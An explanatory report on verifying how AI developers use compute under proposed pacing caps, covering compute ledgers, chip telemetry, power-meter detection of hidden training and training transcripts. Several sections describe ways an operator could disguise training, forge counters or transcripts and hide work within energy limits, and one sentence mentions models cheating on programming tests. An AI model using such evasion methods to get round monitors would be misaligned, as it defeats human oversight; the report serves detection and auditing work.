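The company first converts all its GPU-hours to a common unit, and the conversion rate can change the result. Suppose a company uses 1,000 hours on new chips for research and 1,000 hours on H100s for customers. If the new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research took 71% of the compute; if it counts as 1.5, research took 60%. Either rate could be defensible, because the new chip may improve on the H100 more in arithmetic speed than in memory speed, and training and inference depend on the two to different degrees. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the rates they use.

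Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates its idle compute, which covers downtime, spare chips kept ready for failures, and new racks not yet in use. Idle time is hard to confirm from a log of work, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as power readings.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that look for misuse, and 4% for other R&D, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% is customer traffic later used for training. A caption describes this 2% as part of the 19%, but the figures add up to 100% only if it is separate. Dean and Larsen count it as capabilities work, which brings that share to 66%. Internal inference is not listed separately and seems to fall under one kind of R&D or the other, depending on its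 purpose.

A second version shows the same company after it shifts compute. The capabilities share falls to 20%, customers get 51%, and misuse classifiers and other R&D get 11% each. Idle compute stays at 7%.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing such a breakdown every two weeks. Each would come with the method, an estimate of the error, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and short descriptions of about 30 projects outside the capabilities category, chosen at random, weighted by compute. They would first make the disclosure part of the safety framework that California already requires from large developers, then move it into financial disclosures or into a regulation with penalties severe enough to deter false figures.

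Anthropic came close to this two months earlier with its own compute figures. It also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations check such metrics, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But its figure of 6% for safety work in one week of July was a share of research compute, whereas Dean and Larsen want shares of all compute. In their example, R&D outside the capabilities category takes 4% of all compute, which is about 6% of R&D compute. Readers who compared Anthropic's 6% directly with the 4% would mistakenly think that Anthropic's share was 50% larger.

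### Classifying experiments

A company's researchers and their agents start thousands of short experiments, and the log records little more than an owner, some code and a dataset for each one. Even someone who reads the code often can't tell what an experiment is for. A researcher who works out why a model cheats on programming tests has learned something about safety and also found a way to make training on those tests more effective.

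Dean and Larsen deal with this by defining the capabilities category broadly, to include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. The category covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that they have no precise definition, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot use compute outside the category to make large advances in capabilities.

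In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to draw the boundary more precisely. They want a definition that still slows progress when companies reword their projects to escape it, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both conditions. But they exempt some activities, including narrow safety work and narrow product development, so that companies can use their remaining compute on safety and outsiders keep access to the models. They would consider dropping the safety and product exemptions if these prove too hard to judge. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss a harmful one.

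They also treat jobs that use very little compute as negligible. This makes the task manageable, because reviewers can concentrate on the largest experiments. It is a reasonable choice if research depends on compute, which is a matter of dispute. Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow it dramatically. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives compute a larger role, on the grounds that researchers who cannot run tests cannot find out which of their ideas work. One model that Tadepalli uses has the form

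software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts its capabilities compute from 66% of the total to 20%, a reduction of about 70%. If its research labor stayed the same, software progress under this model would slow by only about 42%, to (20/66)^0.45 ≈ 58% of its former rate. The slowdown could be larger, because AI agents supply part of the labor and run on the same restricted compute.

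Outsiders also need a way to check the sorting. Park says Anthropic has to publish its category definitions along with its compute figures, and someone has to rerun its classifier on a random subsample. A rerun would catch a company that changed the classifier's results after the fact. But it would repeat any mistake built into the classifier, so the auditor also needs to read some of the experiments and judge them independently.

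Capabilities experiments are the most revealing part of the ledger. A competitor who saw a list of them, with owners, datasets and dates, would learn which ideas a company is pursuing and often which ones failed, because the entries for a failed project would stop. Under Dean and Larsen's design, the public sees these experiments only as part of a percentage, and the 30 projects that the company has to describe all come from outside this category. This makes sense under a cap, because a company then has a motive to pass off capabilities research as safety work and none to do the reverse.

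Suppose a tenth of the compute outside the category really went to capabilities research. By the formula for random samples in the opening section, 30 draws have a 96% chance of including at least one of the mislabeled projects. If only a hundredth did, the chance is 26% in any one disclosure but close to 100% over a year of fresh draws every two weeks. The auditor may still not recognize a mislabeled project when it is drawn, because the company writes the descriptions, and they are useful only if the auditor has compared them with the code.

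### Where inference becomes training

Reinforcement learning alternates between running inference to produce rollouts and updating the model's parameters to reward the successful ones, often within a single job. In Dean and Larsen's log, the company records rollouts as internal inference and marks them in a "feeds into training" field, so the auditor knows to count them as capabilities work. Inference that generates synthetic training data needs the same mark.

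The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* distinguishes inference during deployment from inference during training, and describes how the latter could become a form of self-improvement. A model would use a lot of compute to reach better answers than it could give immediately. The company would train the next model to give those answers directly, then repeat the process. Most of the compute in such a cycle could be inference, so a ledger that put all inference in one category would hide some of the most important capabilities work a company does.

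External inference has the same field because customers' conversations can also end up in training. Dean and Larsen count a conversation as training material even if the company only trains on a paraphrase of it. A company may decide to use a conversation months after publishing the figures for that fortnight, and would then have to correct the old disclosure. An auditor could check this field by tracing the datasets in a training job back to the conversations that went into them.

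Monitoring overlaps with serving too. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has its Claude models judge the safety of a conversation right after each reply. The model already has the conversation in memory, so the assessment takes only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. The same model does both jobs on the same chips within seconds, so the company can only estimate how much chip time went to monitoring. If a company replaced separate classifiers with self-assessment, its published share of compute for safeguards would fall even if it caught more misuse.

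### Conversations the company deletes

Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, under which the provider deletes their prompts and the model's replies. For these customers, Dean and Larsen's log keeps the customer's key, the model, the time window and the number of tokens, but no transcript. The auditor can confirm how much inference took place but not what it was for. Lifland wants auditors to rule out evasions such as a contractor doing AI research for the company that runs the model, but in this log the contractor would look much like a hospital summarizing its notes.

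Billing records could help by showing that a real, independent customer paid for the traffic. A company could also label each conversation before deleting it and keep only the label. Anthropic's self-assessment, which looks for misuse, shows that a model can produce a label at that point with little compute, but a classifier for AI research would need its own tests. Customers with strict confidentiality duties might object even to a label. Counting all deleted traffic as capabilities work would follow Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives, but it would penalize companies whose customers care about privacy.

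Deleted text from internal inference is easier to deal with. The company sets the retention rules for its own staff, so a regulator could require it to keep those transcripts.

### The audit and its margin of error

Lifland divides the auditor's work into checking that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company claims and checking that the company has no hidden compute. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They believe additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even with that incentive.

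How good this is depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means 6% of a reported share, a company that declared 15% for capabilities would be using at most about 16%. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, the true figure could be 21%, well over the cap. Even then, the ledger could distinguish the two versions of the example company, whose capabilities shares are 66% and 20%. But it could not show whether the company had any safety research, since R&D outside the capabilities category takes only 4% in the original version.

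The sums are also large. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Six percent of that is almost $600 million, more than the $433 million the company spent in all of 2023.

A company could game the ledger by misclassifying research, by moving it to compute that the ledger doesn't cover, or by hiding it among entries that get little scrutiny. Dean and Larsen worry most about the first two, because they can happen without anyone deciding to lie. Once a cap applies, staff have an incentive to label borderline projects in a way that keeps them outside the cap. Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure state explicitly that the company is not doing any of these things. They expect that a chief executive who faces real liability for this statement will order more thorough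 internal checks. They accept that this would not stop executives who are willing to lie, or a conspiracy that the leadership doesn't know about.

Outside compute is plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. An inventory of the chips a company owns would not be enough either, because some developers rent most of the compute they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. The ledger therefore has to record all the compute a developer uses, whether owned or rented, and the auditor needs records from cloud providers and from any other company whose models the developer pays for.

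### What the split reveals, and what the ledger costs

The public percentages reveal much less than the log. Anthropic's IPO filing already shows roughly how much of its compute spending goes on serving customers, so publishing a similar share would do it little harm. A figure every two weeks is more sensitive. Competitors could infer from a sudden rise in the capabilities share that a large training run had started, and from a fall that it had finished. Publishing less often would hide the timing, but a company could then exceed a cap for longer before anyone noticed.

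Lifland would give up publication if necessary, because the auditor's check is the essential part. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes ways to track how much of AI research has been automated, also allows for metrics that companies share only with governments or auditors. The public would then see less of the evidence, as happened with an audit that Anthropic agreed to in 2026. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, which is a sensible minimum for any audit of a compute ledger.

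Cost is a weaker objection to the logging than to the audit, because companies already record many of these fields for billing and scheduling. Storing the transcripts, classifying the experiments and supporting 26 audits a year would be new work. Dean and Larsen reply that later regulation would be faster to write and more workable if companies had already built and tested the process. A regulator could also save money by simplifying the categories, but this would restrict some useful safety research too.

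### Rival proposals and a first bill

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and that many proposed mechanisms are flawed. Leicht still expects governments to attempt pacing, and warns that they will adopt a bad version if nobody has prepared a better one.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, would rather temporarily block companies from using new models internally than make them reallocate compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) reply that a cap on AI R&D compute is about as good as such a delay or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap would slow research immediately and the delay would have more lasting benefits. Lifland argued earlier that a delay on internal use also needs the ledger, so the choice between the two policies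 matters less for whether a company has to keep a log than for which fields an auditor relies on.

A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, contains both measures. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would limit the percentage of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. If it passes, the cap will take effect on 1 April 2027, and covered companies will need a way to show what percentage they used.

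## Chip counters and power readings

A compute ledger depends on the operator's account of what each job did. Chips also leave physical evidence of their work, because their power draw, temperature and memory use follow different patterns in training and inference. A log of these readings contains no model, data or code, but an auditor could use it to check whether a chip recorded as serving customers was training a model instead.

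Researchers have tried to work out from chip counters and power readings what kind of work a chip did and how much of it. They have had more success identifying the kind of work than estimating the amount.

### Nine counters read once a second

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that recent Nvidia chips already provide: power draw, temperature, how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host computer. Reading them once a second does not noticeably slow the chip.

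Researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. The workloads included training, inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the runs, they disguised training as something else. A classifier learned from labeled examples to sort 30-second samples into training and everything else, and it was right 98.2% of the time.

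Training has a recognizable repeating pattern, because a backward pass and a parameter update follow each forward pass, while inference has only forward passes. A single reading is not enough to tell them apart. Of the 286 non-training set-ups that Rahman and Tajdari tried, 101 did about as much arithmetic per byte of data moved as training does. The classifier therefore relies on how the readings change over time.

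Over five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. It recognized every disguise it had been trained on. A real cheater would invent a new one, so it is more useful to test the classifier on a disguise left out of its training data. In that test, it averaged 92.2% across 20 families of disguise. It did worst in the last round, when Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises knowing fully how an earlier version worked, and detection fell to between 43% and 87%.

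The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed inference with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a few parameters. LoRA is a poor way to pre-train a large model, so this failure matters more for rules about fine-tuning and experiments than for rules about pre-training. When several chips worked together, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of unfamiliar disguises. This is encouraging because large runs need many chips, but the biggest test used only eight chips in one machine.

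### False alarms among honest jobs

The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the samples that were not training. If an auditor used it to check one 30-second sample from each of 10,000 non-training jobs, it would flag 306 of them. If there were also ten hidden training runs, the classifier would probably catch all ten, but only about one alarm in 32 would be correct.

The overall accuracy hides this problem because most of the runs in the study (867 of 1,404) were training. A company that mostly serves customers has far more inference that could be misjudged.

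Watching each job for longer helps with random errors. An hour-long job contains 120 samples, so if all errors were random, an honest job would get three or four false flags an hour, and the auditor could investigate only jobs with flags on most of their samples. But an honest job that resembles training will probably keep resembling it, so the auditor could still have about 300 jobs to investigate. The auditor could also require a higher probability of training before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

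False alarms also reduce the operator's secrecy, since the obvious way to clear a flagged job is to show the auditor its code or output.

Even a perfect classifier would label some important work differently from a ledger. Rollouts and synthetic data generation look like inference in any sensor's readings, but Dean and Larsen count them as capabilities research. The readings also could not show whether an experiment was about safety.

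### Who controls the counters

All these results assume that nobody can tamper with the counters, but at present an operator can. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that even advanced chips such as Nvidia's H100 have no sealed log of their use, and that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. A dishonest operator could show the auditor old readings from genuine inference while it trained a model.

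This is less of a problem when a cloud provider monitors its customers, because a customer controls only its own software. Rahman and Tajdari say that when a company runs its own chips, the hardware would have to provide three guarantees. The operator must be unable to alter the counters as the monitoring program reads them. Each reading must have a signature from a key built into the hardware, with protection against replaying old readings. The verifier must be able to confirm that the monitoring program is the approved one.

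Monfared and colleagues look for a way to check chip use without trusted counters. A verifier sends the chip a puzzle that occupies its processors or memory and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with something else. The puzzles consume power and take time from the chip's normal work, and the researchers regard the results as rough indicators of use, not proof. The verifier also learns little from a slow answer about what else the chip was doing.

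An independent power meter can sometimes expose a disguise that the chip's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one of their computers into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's own. The rest of the machine used 68 to 80 watts in ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts with some of the disguises, because they made the main processor work much harder.

### Sensors outside the chip

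A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by bringing its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models left out of its training data. The brief parameter update at the end of each training step was the clearest sign of training.

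To fool this probe, an operator has to change the work itself. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the others, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, again based on LoRA, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked specifically for the parameter update raised detection to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp compare this favorably with the chip counters, although they misquote Rahman and Tajdari's average for unfamiliar disguises as 98.2% instead of 92.2%.

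But somebody has to install and guard a probe on every chip. A meter on a building's power supply would be much simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding a large training run in such a meter's readings. During such a run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. The method tracks this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down.

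The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The researchers tried eight ways of hiding the beat, and only one often defeated the program. The most effective version of that method hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the program still caught 87% of the runs over a full day. With this version, training a small language model equally well took 93% more compute.

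The detection rates, however, come entirely from simulated power readings. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own simulation of inference and have not compared it with recordings from a real data center. They also did not simulate a battery big enough to smooth out the beat, though an operator might legitimately install one to protect the electricity grid. Some other work, including large batches of inference, has a similar beat, so an alarm would not prove that anyone was training.

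### Three ways to do compute accounting

A verifier that has recognized training still needs compute accounting to determine how much of it took place. Baker and colleagues describe three options for this accounting.

Option A counts active chip-hours, for example with an electricity meter on each server, and calculates how many the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × MFU).

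The meter alone is not enough, because the verifier has to examine the workload to confirm the declared model FLOP, which exclude repeated calculations. The verifier also has to choose a value for model FLOP utilization (MFU). A high value is safer, because a low one would leave the operator room to hide other work.

Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100. One chip can do at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At an MFU of 50%, the run needs

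10²⁵ / (3.56 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 5.6 million GPU-hours.

At 40%, it needs 7.0 million GPU-hours. If an honest operator achieved 40% but the verifier assumes 50%, 1.4 million GPU-hours are unaccounted for. These look the same as hidden work and would be enough to train a second model with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a company that trained on 100,000 of these chips all year, the same ten-point gap would leave 175 million GPU-hours unaccounted for, enough to train a model with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

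The honest operator can clear itself only by revealing its efficiency, perhaps by letting the verifier time part of the run again. This gives away a trade secret and may expose the code behind it. The verifier also has to consider whether the operator slowed the code down for the test. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed MFU on the best that similar runs have achieved in practice. They also suggest that the verifier help an inefficient operator reach that level. Rival governments may dislike this because it amounts to technology transfer.

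Option B counts operations instead of hours. The verifier estimates the total from power readings, by multiplying the energy used by the number of operations the chip performs per joule. It compares this total with

hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × HFU / MFU.

The ratio of HFU to MFU accounts for recomputation. If the operator repeated the whole forward pass, the run of 10²⁵ FLOP used a third more hardware operations, or 1.33 × 10²⁵. A cautious verifier would assume a ratio of 1 and treat the extra 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations as possible hidden work. The operator can explain them by revealing how much it recomputed. Alternatively, the rules could limit recomputation, though a complete ban would make training considerably less efficient. Such a limit fits inference better because inference normally involves no recomputation.

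Option C looks for the physical signature of each declared workload, such as its pattern of power draw over time:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with the expected signature.

The verifier compares the result with the number of active chip-hours and does not have to guess the MFU, but it must know in advance what sensor readings each declared workload produces. Baker and colleagues also suggest using signatures to support option A, because an operator that exceeded the assumed MFU might produce an unfamiliar pattern.

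For any of these options, the verifier has to decide where to measure. A few standard meters could cover a whole building, but their readings include cooling and other equipment, so the verifier must estimate that consumption and subtract it. Measuring each chip avoids the error in that estimate, but may require design changes to thousands of servers.

### How much work a power reading can hide

Option B works only if a verifier can convert energy into operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because of differences in number format.

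Even within a single 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly depending on which numbers the chip was multiplying. At those rates, 10²⁵ operations take between 3.1 and 6.1 gigawatt-hours, so a reading of 6.1 gigawatt-hours could come from 10²⁵ operations or twice as many. Energy is therefore a poor choice for regulators' third estimate of training compute, even if the reading comes from an independent meter.

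A cheater could run the declared work more cheaply than the verifier expects and spend the saved energy on hidden work. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, cannot exceed either of these limits:

energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − *h*) × 2.

The energy limit is the energy the cheater can free up, divided by 0.51 picojoules, the least energy that a hidden operation adds to the total. The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The time limit is twice the time the declared work leaves free, because the A100 can run an 8-bit format twice as fast as a 16-bit one.

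As *h* rises, the energy limit goes up and the time limit comes down. They meet when *h* is about 0.42, where both equal 1.16. So in the worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format.

A real chip may be unable to reach that worst case, because the declared work, the hidden work and the chip's idle functions would all have to use the least energy they can at the same time. But Kimpson and colleagues ran a schedule that hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity while its energy use stayed within the range of an honest run. The true maximum is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

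Other evidence can reduce the upper limit. It falls to 0.34 if the verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its energy use, and to 0.071 if the verifier can also assume that each hidden operation uses at least as much energy as those in the language-model layers the researchers measured. Ruling out the idle power of a cold chip lowers it further, to 0.059.

That last figure depends on all of these conditions. The re-run helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, since the same operation uses more energy at a higher speed. Otherwise the limit stays near 1, and nobody yet has a practical way to check the clock speed. The figure also assumes that energy use measured on the verifier's chips applies to the operator's with only a small error. The researchers confirmed this for chips of the same model but not for different models.

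Even a limit of 0.059, if it applied to each of 100,000 chips, would allow hidden work equal to the full output of 5,900 of them, which is enough for "large-scale" work as Baker and colleagues define it. The study does not extend its limits to a whole facility, where an operator could also choose how to spread the work among chips. Its measurements are real, unlike the readings in the data-center study, but they come from the chips' own energy counter rather than an external meter.

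### Checking for undeclared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method close to option C on real recordings from one H200. The classifiers described so far all learned from examples of training. Kimpson instead recorded the current the chip drew while idle and during inference, and had a program flag anything that looked different. The verifier then doesn't have to predict how a cheater will disguise training.

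The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the results are consistent with up to six false alarms an hour on a busy server. The tests used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, and did not include the LoRA disguise that had been hardest for other detectors to catch.

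Kimpson also tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. One labeled every sample of prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt, as training. The other labeled most prefill as inference but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. These errors occurred even though both studies used H200 chips, so a classifier that does well in one study may need much more testing before a regulator can rely on it elsewhere.

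The program that learned only the declared work had a different problem with unfamiliar jobs. It flagged all prefill when Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, and it raised alarms almost constantly when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. The method therefore suits a company serving a few models for months at a time. It would be hard to use for experiments, because a new kind of experiment might need a reference recording before it could start.

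An operator could also cheat by including training in the reference recordings. The program can then stop detecting training while still accepting honest work, so nobody sees a warning. Kimpson recommends that verifiers supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and then test the program with training they know about.

The ledger entry for idle compute is easier to check because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. In the A100 study, an idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, and in the data-center study, a fully busy one drew about 370. A company that reports 7% of its compute as idle could support that claim with power readings from a trusted meter, without revealing what the other chips were doing.

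### What the readings give away

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine counters privacy-preserving because reading them gives no access to model weights, training data or hyperparameters. But other researchers have recovered such secrets from the physical effects of computation.

Maia (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, attached a $3 magnetic sensor to a graphics chip's power cable and recovered the arrangement of a neural network's layers and its hyperparameters from the signal of a single query. The method works because a chip evaluates a network one layer after another, and the layers leave distinguishable traces. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, recovered complete architectures from a chip's electromagnetic emissions at a distance of several meters.

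These results do not show that anyone could do the same with counters read once a second. A chip can run hundreds of layers between readings, so the readings miss most of the detail the magnetic sensor picked up. The privacy claim is therefore much stronger for slow counters than for "telemetry" in general.

| Reading | What a verifier can learn | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counters, once a second | Whether a chip is training | Memory use and the timing of jobs |
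| Building power, a few times a second | Whether a large training run is under way | When large runs start and stop |
| Current in a chip's power cable, thousands or millions of times a second | Whether the work matches the declaration | Layers and hyperparameters |
| Electromagnetic emissions | Possibly the clock speed | The complete architecture |

Slow counters still reveal some information. If a model stores each parameter in two bytes, a chip using 140 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 70 billion of them. Readings from a whole cluster would show a competitor when a company started a large run and whether it stopped early. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research in which one program recovered the architecture of a model running on the same machine by reading power and energy counters, so a signal is not necessarily harmless just because it comes from software.

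Clock speed is the most awkward case. The verifier needs to know it before a re-run can narrow the limits on hidden work, and Kimpson and colleagues suggest measuring it with an antenna beside the rack. But an antenna can also pick up the kind of emissions from which Xiao and colleagues recovered model architectures.

A verifier can keep less than its sensor records. Kimpson's probe took about a million readings in each five-second sample, but the program used only 25 numbers calculated from them. A sealed device could calculate those numbers and delete the readings, though someone would still have to test how much the numbers reveal. Recording more slowly also helps somewhat. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier did almost as well with one reading in 256, but that is still about 39,000 a second. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting the operator inspect the equipment before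 installation and examining the recordings only on site, under supervision.

### A public telemetry observatory

Nobody has published tests of these detectors on a real cluster of thousands of chips. AI companies have little reason to publish labeled readings from their large clusters, and independent researchers, who can label their own experiments, have only a few chips. Under one proposal, publicly funded computing centers would contribute readings from known workloads to a public observatory. The observatory would start with the counters that chips already have and add other sensors later.

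Switzerland's Alps supercomputer is a possible starting point. It has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and researchers used it to train Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are public. A project like this has fewer secrets to protect. Researchers could test the privacy claims directly by trying to recover the architecture from the readings and comparing their answer with the published one.

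The observatory would be most useful for measuring false alarms, since it would contain large amounts of honest work. It would reveal less about cheating, because nobody would suspect the centers that volunteered. Researchers would have to run disguised training on the same machines to learn how well the detectors work against an uncooperative operator.

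## Training transcripts for pre-training

Power readings can suggest that a chip was training a model, but they reveal little about which model or what data. A training transcript is a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat part of the run. It contains the training code, the hyperparameters, the data in the order it was used, the random seeds, and checkpoints saved during the run. A random seed is the number from which a program generates random-looking choices, such as a model's initial weights, so the same program started from the same seed makes the same choices.

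A verifier that trusts the transcript can calculate the training compute from the model's size and the number of tokens. It can also examine the data and see whether the model started from scratch or from an earlier model's weights. Checking that the transcript is genuine is harder. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every run would need as much compute as all AI developers combined. The verifier therefore repeats only a few short pieces of a run.

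### From saved weights to a re-run

During training, the operator saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, as developers already do in large runs. Each checkpoint should include the optimizer state as well as the weights. The optimizer is the part of the training program that computes how far to move each parameter, and common optimizers keep running averages of earlier updates. Nobody can reproduce the next update accurately without those averages.

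The operator then commits to the record by giving the verifier hashes of it. Shavit suggests committing to the data and hyperparameters before training starts. At that point the operator doesn't know what weights the run will produce, so it can't work backwards from them to a false dataset. During training, the operator hashes each checkpoint as it saves it and sends the verifier the hash.

After receiving the commitments, the verifier chooses segments, which are the stretches of training between consecutive checkpoints. It picks some at random and others because they look odd, for instance because the weights changed much more than in neighboring segments.

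To re-run a segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the same batches in the same order, and compares the resulting weights with the second checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly, so it needs a measure of how close they are. Choi and colleagues use

error = distance between the two results / average distance the weights moved in the segment.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all parameters. If the weights moved 10 units in both versions and the results are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier can set its tolerance by running the same segment several times to see how much the results vary.

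A successful re-run shows only that one checkpoint follows from the one before it. An operator could still take a finished model, declare that its weights were the random starting point, and report no training. To prevent this, the verifier can require the operator to generate the initial weights from a short seed with a public program. The verifier then runs the same program on the seed and checks that the weights match. If the run continued from an earlier model, that model needs a transcript too.

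### Proof-of-learning and its forgers

Training transcripts were first proposed as a way to settle who owns a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) imagined a dispute between a company and a thief who had copied its finished weights. Only the company would have the intermediate checkpoints, and the researchers argued that reconstructing a plausible set from the final weights would take at least as much work as training.

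They tested re-runs on two small image classifiers. For one of them, repeating a single training step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated all 78,000 steps from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, the error was about 96%, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. This is why the verifier compares weights segment by segment. Saving a checkpoint after each pass through the dataset (every 390 steps) kept the error well below that of a full repeat.

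To save compute, Jia and colleagues would re-run only the segments where the weights change most, since a forger who skips most of the training has to make large jumps. But a forger who knows this rule can divide a large jump into small ones. Choi and colleagues describe further attacks found by other researchers, in which a forger chooses starting weights that look random but lie close to the final ones, or designs training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction.

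Shavit adapted the idea in 2023 to check whether companies and governments follow rules on training. This is a harder problem, because the suspected cheater is now the party that trained the model. It can base a forgery on the true transcript, and it may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than it used on the original run.

Shavit's proposal also connects transcripts to particular chips. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally copy the model weights in the chip's memory and store a hash of them. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the operator would have to produce a transcript leading to those weights. If each chip took a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors who examined 60 chips a year at a company with 100,000 would have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its end.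 A run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP occupies fewer chips, so inspectors would have to examine nearly 3,000.

Snapshots help when an operator withholds a transcript, because a snapshot with no matching transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. But the scheme depends on firmware that the operator cannot tamper with and on the inspectors knowing about all the chips.

### Testing every segment cheaply

Random re-runs are unlikely to find a single point where two genuine runs were falsely joined, as the opening section explained. Choi and colleagues looked for tests that need little enough computation to apply to every segment. They called the overall task proof-of-training-data, in which an operator proves which data produced a given set of weights.

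Their first tool stops the operator from choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. The operator hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a short random number, and hashes the result to get a seed. A public program turns this seed into the initial weights and the data order. Changing one character of one document changes the seed, and therefore both the weights and the order. An operator who wanted to substitute a false dataset afterwards would have to find one whose shuffled order happened to fit the real checkpoints.

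The second tool relies on the fact that a model temporarily remembers what it has just read. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text, is lower for recent training data than for similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues define the memorization of a text as

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on this text.

If the transcript is accurate, memorization of a segment's data should jump at the checkpoint right after that segment. The verifier samples some of the data and counts how many items show a bigger jump than the median for the whole training set. If the declared order were false, about half of them would, and the chance of at least 15 out of 20 doing so would be about 2%. The verifier can combine results from many checkpoints to get much stronger evidence.

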